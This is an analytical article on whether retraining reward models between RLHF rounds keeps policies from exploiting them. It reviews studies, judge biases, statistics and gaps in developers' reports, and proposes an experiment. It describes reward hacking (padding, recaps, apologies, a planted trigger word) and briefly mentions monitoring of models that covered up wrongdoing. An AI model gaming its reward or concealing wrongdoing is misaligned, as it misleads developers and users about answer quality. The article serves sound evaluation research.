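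The clearest exception is NVIDIA's three rounds of RPO for Nemotron-4 340B, each of which continued from the previous checkpoint. But RPO trains on answers supplied in advance, so the policy could not search for new exploits as a PPO policy can. The risk shown in the simulation applies more directly to the continuous runs of Ziegler and colleagues, MiniMax and Moonshot, in which a policy damaged early in the run would have had to recover.

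None of the companies describes combining reward models from successive rounds. The results at 160 million parameters suggest that this might be worth testing at larger sizes, although each extra model increases the compute needed for scoring.

### What a small simulation leaves out

Llama 3's largest policy has nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the policy in this simulation. The simulation's first reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models in their set-up barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000. Such a weak reward model is easy to exploit and to improve, so refresh probably looks more effective here than it would after Anthropic's first 44,000 comparisons. The collapse beyond 200 nats is also far outside the range Stiennon and colleagues reported for their PPO policies.

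The simulated labeller's judgements are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, and the experiment treats them as the truth. If the labeller favoured broken web addresses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did, the simulation would count an increase in them as progress. The tasks were also single instructions with answers of at most 256 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long conversations or agents.

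Wolf and colleagues caution that PPO doesn't ensure that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. This is one of the conditions under which known theoretical results guarantee that repeated retraining settles down.

### Separating the reward model from the KL penalty

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model without collecting new judgements. They reweighted the old comparisons so that a pair counted for more if the current policy had become more likely to write both answers. The experiment includes the kind of control that is missing elsewhere, although it isn't a full refresh. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries to reference summaries.

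| Training run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 59.6% |
| The same, with PPO's value model and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| Fixed reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The full method beat ordinary PPO by 12.1 points, but 7.9 of them came from moving the KL penalty's reference point, with the reward model unchanged. Retraining the reward model accounts for at most the other 4.2. Each figure comes from a single run, and PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds in the main experiment. A company that changed both between rounds could easily credit the reward model with a gain that came mostly from changing the penalty.

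Even the 4.2 points are hard to attribute to the weights. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that had become a million times more likely gained at most 1.4% in weight. No run in the table retrained the reward model without the weights, a comparison that would have shown whether they mattered.

In the same experiment, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 answers worked better than after every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this was because PPO's value model had to start again after each retraining and was inaccurate at first.

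In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) updated part of the reward model at every training step. Their reward model also reads the policy's internal activations, and it learns from pairs of answers that it scored highest and lowest. On summarisation, this raised the win rate by 6.3 points over reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. But because the labels come from the reward model's own scores, an answer it overrates can become the preferred one in the next update, and correcting that would require new human judgements.

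### When every answer has the same flaw

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee ran five rounds in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) with a 7-billion-parameter policy, much larger than the one in the four-round simulation. They had trained it to give better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for quality. It did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the content was similar. But the rankings gave the reward model no way to distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for quality.

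The share of answers containing "AI" started at 19.4% and rose to nearly 100% in the first round. Each later round added comparisons for 2,560 new prompts, retrained the reward model on the pooled data and restarted from the initial policy, much like Anthropic's procedure. The share rose just as quickly in the second and third rounds and more slowly in the fourth. Retraining did not substantially suppress it until the fifth round. By then, the policy's quality was also improving more slowly.

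The delay occurs because once nearly every answer contains the word, both answers in a pair usually do, and choosing between them reveals nothing about the word. The new comparisons helped only by diluting the misleading old ones. A refresh corrects a flaw quickly only if labellers see answers with and without it, which is a reason to show them answers from several policies, as Anthropic and Apple did. The experiment planted an unusually strong link between the word and quality, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training.

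### Can retraining make matters worse?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a policy in training also determines what its next reward model will learn from, an influence that standard methods ignore. Their analysis shows how a policy could keep exploiting a weakness in the reward model while its answers push that model further into error. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

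Their remedy adjusts the reward to account for the policy's influence on the next reward model. The simplest version compares an answer's scores from two successive reward models. If the newer model scores the answer lower, the older one had probably overrated it, so the policy receives a further penalty for it.

With a 1-billion-parameter policy, a judge preferred the corrected method to standard repeated RLHF in 54.6% of non-tied comparisons. A version with direct access to the simulated labeller won 63.2%. Both methods in each comparison retrained the reward model, so the results do not show that standard retraining is worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. The researchers retrained only its final layer, which limited what it could learn. Anthropic's and Meta's large reward models, trained on pooled data, should be less vulnerable.

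### A frozen reward that lasted

A fixed reward does not always become less accurate during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies against a frozen learned reward and tracked how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. In the runs that stayed healthy, its accuracy showed no significant trend over 310 steps, even as the policy changed.

Runs that used the reward model's continuous score as the reward declined later in training, as the policies exploited a remaining length bias. Reducing the score to pass or fail lowered peak performance somewhat but kept training stable. The decline therefore came from a flaw that the frozen reward model had from the start, not from a loss of its ability to recognise correct answers.

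Rubrics can also be overoptimized. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies trained on an initial rubric for health or finance questions peaked early and then declined quickly. Overoptimization began much later with rubrics that the researchers had repeatedly refined using varied, excellent answers. They made these refinements before training began, so covering good answers in advance can partly replace a refresh.

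## How were the gains measured, and what could each measure miss?

Researchers can look up the gold reward in a simulation, but companies have no such score for their real models. They used substitutes: the latest reward model's own score, a second reward model, an LLM judge, human comparison and benchmarks. None of these alone can reveal overoptimization, which Lambert describes as a reward model's score continuing to improve while results on held-out tests or in human judgement eventually get worse. Detecting it therefore requires both the reward model's score and a second measure that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

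| Measure | Who relied on it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reward model's score | Meta, for Llama 2 and its character chatbots | That training raised the reward | It rises whether answers improve or exploit a flaw |
| Second reward model | Anthropic, in its split-data test; Meta, for Llama 2 | That the policy has learned one reward model's quirks, if the two scores diverge | Errors that both models share keep the scores together |
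| LLM judge | Meta, for Llama 2; NVIDIA, for Nemotron-4; Ai2, for Olmo 3 | Whether a judge outside the training loop also sees a gain | Judges can favour length, style, answer order or their own model family |
| Human comparison | Anthropic, Meta, Apple and NVIDIA | Whether people prefer the new answers, and by how much the reward model overrates them | Samples are often small, and raters may share the biases in the training data |
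| Benchmarks | NVIDIA and Ai2, after each stage of training | Whether skills with checkable answers have survived | They say little about padding, tone or flattery |

### A rising win rate with no improvement

Suppose people don't care whether an answer ends with a short recap, but the better answers in the training comparisons happened to include one more often. The reward model therefore adds one point for a recap. A developer trains three versions of a policy and compares each with the original model, which never writes recaps. The answers are otherwise equally good. By the reward model's scores, an answer with a recap beats the original model's answer 73% of the time, and an answer without one wins 50% of the time. A second reward model, trained on other comparisons from the same collection, adds 0.8 points for a recap.

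| Version (invented) | Answers with a recap | Win rate, current reward model | Win rate, second reward model | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 71% | 67% | 50% |

A policy can appear to improve steadily on the reward model's score even though nobody prefers its answers. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Its score could not reveal this flaw, because every apology raised the score.

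The second reward model rises almost as fast because better answers tended to have recaps throughout the collected data, a pattern that Anthropic's split-data test misses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimization by the gap between the optimized reward model and a held-out reference model. That works in simulations, where the reference model supplies the gold reward. In the invented example, the two reward models differ by only 4 points on version 3, while people differ from the current reward model by 21. A gap between two reward models is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that the reward model is sound.

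It helps to train the second reward model on different people's choices, as Meta did with the more general reward model for Llama 2. But people in different datasets can share tastes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models can learn this preference, so two models trained on unrelated data may both reward padding.

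Choosing the policy with the highest reward score, as Meta did within each round of Llama 2, favours candidates that the reward model overrates. It is a form of best-of-n applied to whole models.

### When the yardstick changes

Suppose the developer in the example now retrains the reward model, and the new one no longer rewards recaps. The developer then trains a fourth version that drops the recaps and gives better answers. People prefer it to the original 55% of the time, and the new reward model gives it the same win rate. A chart of each version's win rate, measured by the reward model in use at the time, would show 52%, 62%, 71% and 55%, a sharp decline in the only round that improved the answers.

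Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the same judge produced them. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on new test data may fall only because better policies give annotators pairs of responses that are closer in quality, as in Llama 2's later batches. To find out whether the reward model has worsened, a developer has to test the old and new versions on the same pairs, as Meta later did for its character chatbots.

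Asking people to compare each version with the one before doesn't depend on a reward model, but the results are hard to add up because the prompts and annotators change from round to round and the errors accumulate. Linking the first version to the fifth takes four comparisons. If each has a margin of error of 4 points, the total change has a margin of about 8.

A better design is to set aside a fixed group of prompts, have every version answer them, and ask people to judge all the answers in one study, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which. Differences between versions then can't come from changes in the prompts or the judges. If Meta had compared all ten pairs of Llama 2's five versions on 584 prompts, with three raters for each comparison, it would have needed 17,520 judgements, only about 7% of the comparisons in Llama 2's last weekly batch. The prompts may become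 too easy as the models improve, but a developer that has kept its old versions can have them answer harder prompts too.

### What LLM judges add of their own

An LLM judge from another company was not trained on the developer's annotations, so it is less likely to share the reward model's errors. Meta used GPT-4 as a judge for this reason. However, research from 2025 and 2026 has found that LLM judges have clear preferences of their own.

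In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from those families, though no judge rated its own answers. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Over 9,312 judgements, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The more obvious method, measuring how much a judge prefers its own family to the others, mostly reflected which family wrote the best answers. It put Qwen's bias at 16 points and made Yi look unbiased, whereas the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

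Other studies control for quality in different ways and get less uniform results. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of 5,364 answers as the reference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harder on its own. *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% below those of other judges to 90% above. Because the bias varies this much, a developer can't remove it by subtracting a standard correction.

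A judge's bias does no harm to a comparison between two rounds if it stays constant, but it can inflate the gains if it grows with training. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family, and that controlling for this familiarity shrank their preference for that family by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, but if it does, a policy trained on more and more answers written or selected by models from the judge's family could keep scoring higher without getting better. Ai2 had GPT-4o rate the preference data for Tülu 3, so another GPT-4 model would not be a fully independent judge of the result.

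The order of the answers also affects the verdict. In the same experiment, swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself in 50%. Meta randomised the order for GPT-4, which stops position from favouring either model, but verdicts based on position still pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge followed position in half the pairs, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 55%. This may partly explain why Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank when GPT-4 replaced Meta's reward models as the judge. However, GPT-4 may have been more consistent than the judges in the experiment, which were open models from 2024.

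LLM judges' biases towards length and style are the most serious for measuring overoptimization, because reward models often share them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues review earlier studies that found LLM judges favouring wordy answers and certain styles, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of an answer also affects how strongly a judge favours its own answers. If the policy learns to pad its answers, the reward model and the judge may both give it higher scores. Some evaluations now correct for length, which helps with that bias but not with others.

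Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. The choice of judges also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

### How precise were the comparisons?

Meta's GPT-4 comparison used 584 helpfulness prompts. For a win rate p over n independent prompts, the usual 95% interval is

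p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 60%, that gives about ±4 points, or ±2.4 for the 1,586 safety prompts. A win rate of 60% is clearly above 50%, but small gains between versions are harder to establish. A rise from 56% to 60% on separate sets of 584 prompts would have an interval of nearly ±6 points. Using the same prompts for both versions usually narrows the interval, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Leaving out ties reduces n and widens the interval. To measure a single win rate to within one point, a developer would need about 9,200 prompts.

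These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which prompts were included in the test. Adding more prompts would not correct a judge's bias toward long answers.

Human comparison is the most direct check. Anthropic found through such comparisons that its reward model had predicted larger Elo gains than crowdworkers saw. But human comparison has problems too. Llama 2-Chat led ChatGPT by 3.5 points in Meta's human evaluation. If each of the roughly 4,000 prompts counts once, the interval is about ±2.6 points, so the lead is probably real but may be very small. Touvron and colleagues found that agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect, and was towards the lower end for closely matched models such as these two. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and in longer conversations the raters judged only the last answer.

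NVIDIA's human evaluation of Nemotron-4 340B was much smaller. Trained annotators graded answers to 136 prompts on a six-point scale, and NVIDIA converted the grades into wins, ties and losses against a version of GPT-4. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nemotron won 28.19%, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%. These percentages correspond to 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses, for a total of 408 ratings, three per prompt. Nemotron led by 12 ratings, or 2.9 percentage points.

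If all 408 ratings were independent, the interval around that lead would be ±7 points. But three ratings of the same pair of answers tend to be alike, and if they carried no more information than one rating, the interval would be ±12 points. Either way, the evaluation can't establish which model was better. Results for individual types of task are even less certain. For example, NVIDIA names extraction as one of two areas where Nemotron did worse, but only eight of its prompts tested extraction. Assuming the same share of ties, the interval for that result is at least ±29 points.

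There are many ties partly because two answers with the same grade count as a tie, even if an annotator would have picked one of them in a direct comparison.

The annotators graded only the finished model, so NVIDIA's stage table has no human judgements. NVIDIA asked them separately whether each answer was the right length, and they found 20.1% of Nemotron's answers too long, compared with 25.7% of GPT-4's. Asking that question after every round would have shown whether the policy was learning to pad its answers.

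### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

Touvron and colleagues argued that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves Llama 2-Chat. Later research supports this claim when the reward model only selects answers, but supports it much less when a policy trains against the reward model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model has to find the best of four answers or, in one category, score every correct answer above the wrong ones. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.87. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, the test identified the weak ones. But among the reward models built to suit the policy, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test all produced about equally good policies.

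Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they had started from a different model than the policy had. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. A retrained reward model's benchmark accuracy is thus a better guide for a procedure like Llama 3's, which selected answers, than for Anthropic's, which used PPO.

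*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can also mislead when the policy's answers differ a lot from those in the benchmark.

A reward model can also choose the better reply for a bad reason. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model compares a sympathetic reply and a clinical one to someone who froze during a presentation. It correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A benchmark would count this as a success, but a policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points.

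The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two reward models with almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices on that benchmark, compared with 40% for the other. Across all the reward models tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while a score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and another AI model decided which reasons were sound.

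### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Benchmarks that test the policy itself stay the same from round to round unless someone changes them. NVIDIA found that 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, mathematics and coding in MT-Bench were wrong. Scores on its corrected version are 0.8 points lower on average, while the second and third rounds of Nemotron's preference optimization each changed the score by about 0.1. NVIDIA used the corrected version for every stage, so its scores can be compared across rounds but not with scores on the original test.

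Benchmarks also leave out much of what people dislike about overoptimized models. Lambert notes that too much RLHF can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even when no reward hacking is measurable.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide a decline. In one of the runs by Lai and colleagues, the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 57.6 after training against a reward model. Its scores fell on all five tests with checkable answers, including from 67.6 to 58.3 on a mathematics competition, but rose on all three tests of general conversation, which LLM judges grade. The policy may have become better at conversation and worse at mathematics, or it may have learned to write responses that LLM judges score highly. Having people compare its conversations from before and after training would help show which happened.

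## What do the reports leave out, and how much does it matter?

To judge whether refreshing the reward model keeps a policy from exploiting it, a reader needs the reward model's predictions and people's judgements for every round, and some idea of what would have happened without the refresh. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA published some of the predictions and judgements. None of them published a frozen-reward control, which is a comparison run with the same number of rounds but an unchanging reward model. This is the most serious omission, because without that control outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from the refresh.

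### Eight items in four reports

| Item | Bai and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | Llama 3 | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-reward control | Partly: equal-sized datasets, one round each | Absent | Absent | Absent: no refreshed run to compare |
| Human evaluation of every round | Partly: snapshots of the final policies | Partly: major versions only | Partly: image experiments, no figures | Absent: finished model only |
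| Reward model accuracy on old and new policies | Partly: final reward model only | Partly: final reward models, pooled test data | Absent | Absent: public benchmark only |
| KL divergence by round | Partly: a typical range | Absent: penalty setting only | Absent | Absent |
| Exploits found | Reported | Partly: excessive caution | Partly: emojis and apologies, cause unclear | Absent |
| Failed or abandoned rounds | Partly: unstable runs | Partly: V3's regression, no figures | Partly: training on the model's own output | Partly: side effects of long DPO training |
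| Annotation volume and cost | Partly: volume by phase | Partly: volume by week | Partly: shares by type | Partly: about 20,000 human examples |
| Reason for stopping | Absent | Partly: for PPO, not for the five versions | Absent | Absent |

Only one of the 32 entries is a full report. Meta's later paper on character chatbots did better on two items, because it tested old and new reward models on the same comparisons and had people or live users judge the successive versions. It didn't include a run with the reward model frozen either.

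### Why the frozen-reward control matters most

Meta kept retraining its reward models while developing Llama 2-Chat, but it also changed much else between V3 and V5. It widened the pool of answers used for fine-tuning, added PPO, and introduced Ghost Attention, a technique that trains a model to keep following an instruction throughout a conversation. In Touvron and colleagues' tests, a model without Ghost Attention retained such an instruction 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. A model trained with it did so every time, up to the twentieth turn. People might well prefer V5 to V3 for this improvement alone, which has nothing to do with the reward model.

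The prompts changed too. Meta scored sampled answers to each batch of prompts, and both the typical and best scores fell from one batch to the next, which the team took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. A policy that trains on harder prompts may improve even if its reward model stays the same. In NVIDIA's procedure for Nemotron-4, a stronger base model is another possible cause of improvement, because the company aligned successive checkpoints while pretraining continued.

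Let Q be the share of comparisons that a policy wins against some fixed competitor. Then

total gain = Q(after k rounds with refresh) − Q(at the start)

gain from refresh = Q(after k rounds with refresh) − Q(after k rounds with a frozen reward model)

The companies' reports give at most the total gain, not the part that came from retraining the reward model. If a policy rises from 50% to 62% over five rounds, and would have reached 59% with a frozen reward model, retraining accounts for 3 of the 12 points. The difference between the total gain and retraining's share can be large in practice. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiment, about two thirds of the gain came from moving the KL penalty's reference point while the reward model stayed the same.

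Even a frozen-reward control leaves one question open, because a refresh usually adds comparisons as well as newer answers. Anthropic's equal-data experiment controlled for the amount of data, but ran only one round on each side. The same paper offers another way to estimate the effect of quantity. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for reward model accuracy on their helpfulness data, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

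accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log( P / 10¹¹ ) + 0.015 · log( D / 80,000 )

The online phase increased the helpfulness data from 96,000 comparisons to 118,000. Adding 22,000 comparisons of the old kind should raise accuracy by 0.015 · ln(118/96), or about 0.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how much retraining changed accuracy on the new policies' answers. If it rose by several points, the extra quantity could hardly explain the gain.

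### What the other gaps hide

KL divergence matters because a policy that barely moves from its starting point has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. If later policies moved half as far as earlier ones, their scores would be more trustworthy whether or not the reward model was retrained. Bai and colleagues write that divergence was typically below 100 nats. At their KL coefficient of 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy. For Llama 2, Meta reports the coefficient but not the divergence, and readers can't calculate one from the other.

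Leaving out failed runs makes the published rounds look better than a typical round. Meta chose among several candidates at each iteration of Llama 2, and Anthropic cut some runs short when they became unstable. Suppose a developer trains four equally good candidates and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The top scorer will appear, on average, about 2 points better than it is, which looks like progress over a starting model that went through no such selection. A fresh evaluation of the top scorer would remove this effect, but readers need to know how many candidates there were to judge whether the effect matters.

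Testing against a list of known exploits can also give false comfort, because it can't reveal new weaknesses. During Llama 2's red-teaming, Meta checked each new candidate against the prompts that had broken earlier models, and on average the candidate resisted 90% of them. This is a useful measure of whether repairs last, and a similar test would work for reward models. Bai and colleagues describe two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the writer admits to not knowing, while in the other, the writer claims to have searched the web and gives a fluent account with false numbers. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the false answer. A developer could keep a collection of such pairs and publish how each new reward model scores them.

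The most informative omission after the missing control could be the reason for stopping after a given round. NVIDIA observed that Nemotron-4 kept improving with additional rounds of preference optimization, yet it ran three and doesn't explain why. Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy when it stopped collecting comparisons for Llama 2. Either a release date or a further round that made the policy worse would explain both decisions, but a reader who cares about overoptimization would draw very different conclusions from the two explanations.

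Without cost figures, readers also can't tell whether refreshing the reward model is a better use of money than, say, training a larger one. The amount of data collected is only a rough guide to cost, because pay per conversation can vary. Anthropic, for instance, raised crowdworkers' pay for rejection-sampling conversations because the models took longer to answer.

### What closed developers disclose now

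Anthropic's 2022 paper gave the number of comparisons in each phase, the KL coefficient and the learning-rate schedule. The company's recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, describe training much more briefly. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on the training process, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on page 10, which leaves no room for results by round.

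The cards give far more space to how models behave. A card that Anthropic published in April 2026 has sections on large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations during reinforcement learning, on overly aggressive actions, and on cases where the model covered up wrongdoing. Such monitoring might catch an exploit that the reward score does not reveal. The 2022 methods could catch one only through human comparisons. But monitoring does not show whether a new reward model would stop the behaviour.

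The Fable 5 card also reports some regressions. Anthropic found that the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on its website, and planned to address it in training for later models. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the reward was too high for the worse responses or the regression had another cause.

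Other companies have become less open too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but training data and computing power were among the topics they disclosed least about. The comparisons used to train a reward model are training data, so the numbers missing from the table above fall under one of those topics.

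The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. According to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter that year and scored four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) for the first time. The score also covers everything from data acquisition to monitoring after release, so it doesn't measure post-training separately.

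Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned Google's delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. AI21 Labs went against the trend, rising from second-to-last place in Stanford HAI's transparency index in 2023 to first in 2025. But Stanford HAI calls the whole industry systemically opaque about training data, and the index covers both OpenAI and Google.

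### The developers' side

Most of these papers document a product. Touvron and colleagues wanted to describe their fine-tuning in enough detail for others to build on it, not to test whether retraining the reward model between rounds works. A missing control is not a flaw given that aim, but it limits what the paper can prove about retraining.

Running controls at full scale would also cost money, though perhaps not much compared with pretraining. Touvron and colleagues report that one PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours. Even if PPO occupied 1,000 GPUs, repeating it would use at most about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly 2% of the 1.72 million used to pretrain the model. A run with a frozen reward model would need no new training comparisons. Repeating all five versions would cost more, and the team would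 have had other uses for the machines. A smaller policy and reward model would be cheaper, but Anthropic found small reward models easier to exploit, so a small experiment might exaggerate the benefit of retraining the reward model.

The commercial argument is stronger. Meta found that different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance, so a company that has found good annotators and written good instructions for them has something worth protecting. (This is also another reason to want a control, because a refresh may bring in better annotators along with newer answers.)

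In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued against this kind of secrecy. They wrote that language models can do harm in the wrong hands, but that this concern didn't apply to alignment data. They warned that safety could suffer if companies treated alignment as a commercial advantage, and recommended keeping alignment datasets separate from commercial data and sharing them openly. Anthropic released its own helpfulness comparisons. A company that keeps its data private can still publish its reward model's accuracy in each round without revealing any prompts, answers or instructions.

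### Does continued use show that refresh works?

A developer might reply that the industry's continued use of retraining is evidence that it helps. Companies can see results they don't publish, they pay heavily for human comparisons, and several have kept retraining their reward models for years. If retraining did nothing, someone would have noticed and stopped paying for it.

That companies keep retraining their reward models is some evidence that it helps. Meta, for one, kept retraining across three projects, and by the last it had measured how badly old reward models did on new comparisons. But a company may keep collecting comparisons for other reasons, such as getting fresh prompts or teaching the model new skills. Once it has paid for them, retraining the reward model costs little more, so it would probably retrain even for a small benefit.

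The companies also didn't decide independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that retraining the reward model works. Meta followed its Llama 2 procedure for Llama 3, and the InternLM2 team modelled its scheduled updates on Anthropic's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would keep retraining with a probability of 90% if it worked and 60% if it didn't. Learning that one developer has kept the practice would then raise the probability that it works from 50% to 60%. Five independent decisions would raise it to 88%, but if four of the five developers simply copied the other, it would stay at 60%.

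Anyone who treats adoption as evidence for retraining the reward model also has to count, as evidence against it, the labs that now rely less on reward models. Ai2 stopped training them for its main recipes, and NVIDIA moved much of its reinforcement learning to rewards that programs can check. These choices don't prove that retraining fails, since cost and the shift towards mathematics and coding also explain them.

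The larger problem is that a company keeps a procedure if it produces better models, and retraining the reward model can do that even if the policy still exploits it, as the human comparisons at the end of Anthropic's five weeks suggest. Continued use is therefore fair evidence that the whole procedure is worth its cost, but poor evidence that retraining prevents exploitation.

### The smallest experiment that would settle it

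A single refresh is enough for a useful test, provided that the developer changes nothing else:

1. Train a policy with PPO against an initial reward model.
2. Using one set of prompts and one group of annotators, collect 15,000 comparisons of the trained policy's answers and 15,000 of the starting model's answers.
3. Prepare three reward models. The frozen one is the initial reward model, unchanged. The enlarged one also learns from the starting model's answers. The refreshed one learns from the trained policy's answers instead.
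4. Train a new policy against each reward model from the same starting point, with identical prompts and settings, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Save snapshots at the same KL divergences.
5. Ask people who supplied no training data to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. Record the win rate that each reward model predicts for its own policy.

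With 2,400 evaluation prompts, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Touvron and colleagues found that five annotators per comparison gave much the same results as three, so three should be enough. Evaluating one policy for each reward model would then take 21,600 judgements. Adding the 30,000 training comparisons brings the total to about a fifth of the number of comparisons in Llama 2's last weekly batch. Evaluating every seed and snapshot would take more judgements, but the developer could use smaller samples for most of them.

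| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All three policies do equally well with people | The gains in the companies' reports probably came from something else |
| The refreshed and enlarged reward models do equally well, and both beat the frozen one | More comparisons help, whichever model wrote the answers |
| People prefer the refreshed reward model's policy, but its predictions are as inflated as the others' | Refresh improves the policy without reducing exploitation |
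| People prefer the refreshed reward model's policy, and its predictions are less inflated at the same KL divergence | Refresh reduces exploitation |

Inconsistent human choices would affect the three policies alike, so the comparison between them should still be fair. But ordinary evaluators would miss subtle factual errors. In one of Anthropic's examples, a policy explained the origin of "gaol" with mistakes that most readers could find only by looking up the facts. Experts should therefore check the facts in a sample of the answers.

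A developer that lacks the computing power for a frozen-reward control could still publish a table with one row per round. Each row would need the accuracy of the old and new reward models on the same new comparisons, the predicted and human win rates against a fixed competitor, the KL divergence and the number of comparisons collected. A sentence below the table could explain why the rounds ended. Meta had much of this for Llama 2. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, which would give a margin of error of about 3 points on accuracy, easily small enough to detect differences as large as those it later found with its character chatbots. The table would show whether the reward model's predictions became more or less inflated from round to round, though it could not replace the control.
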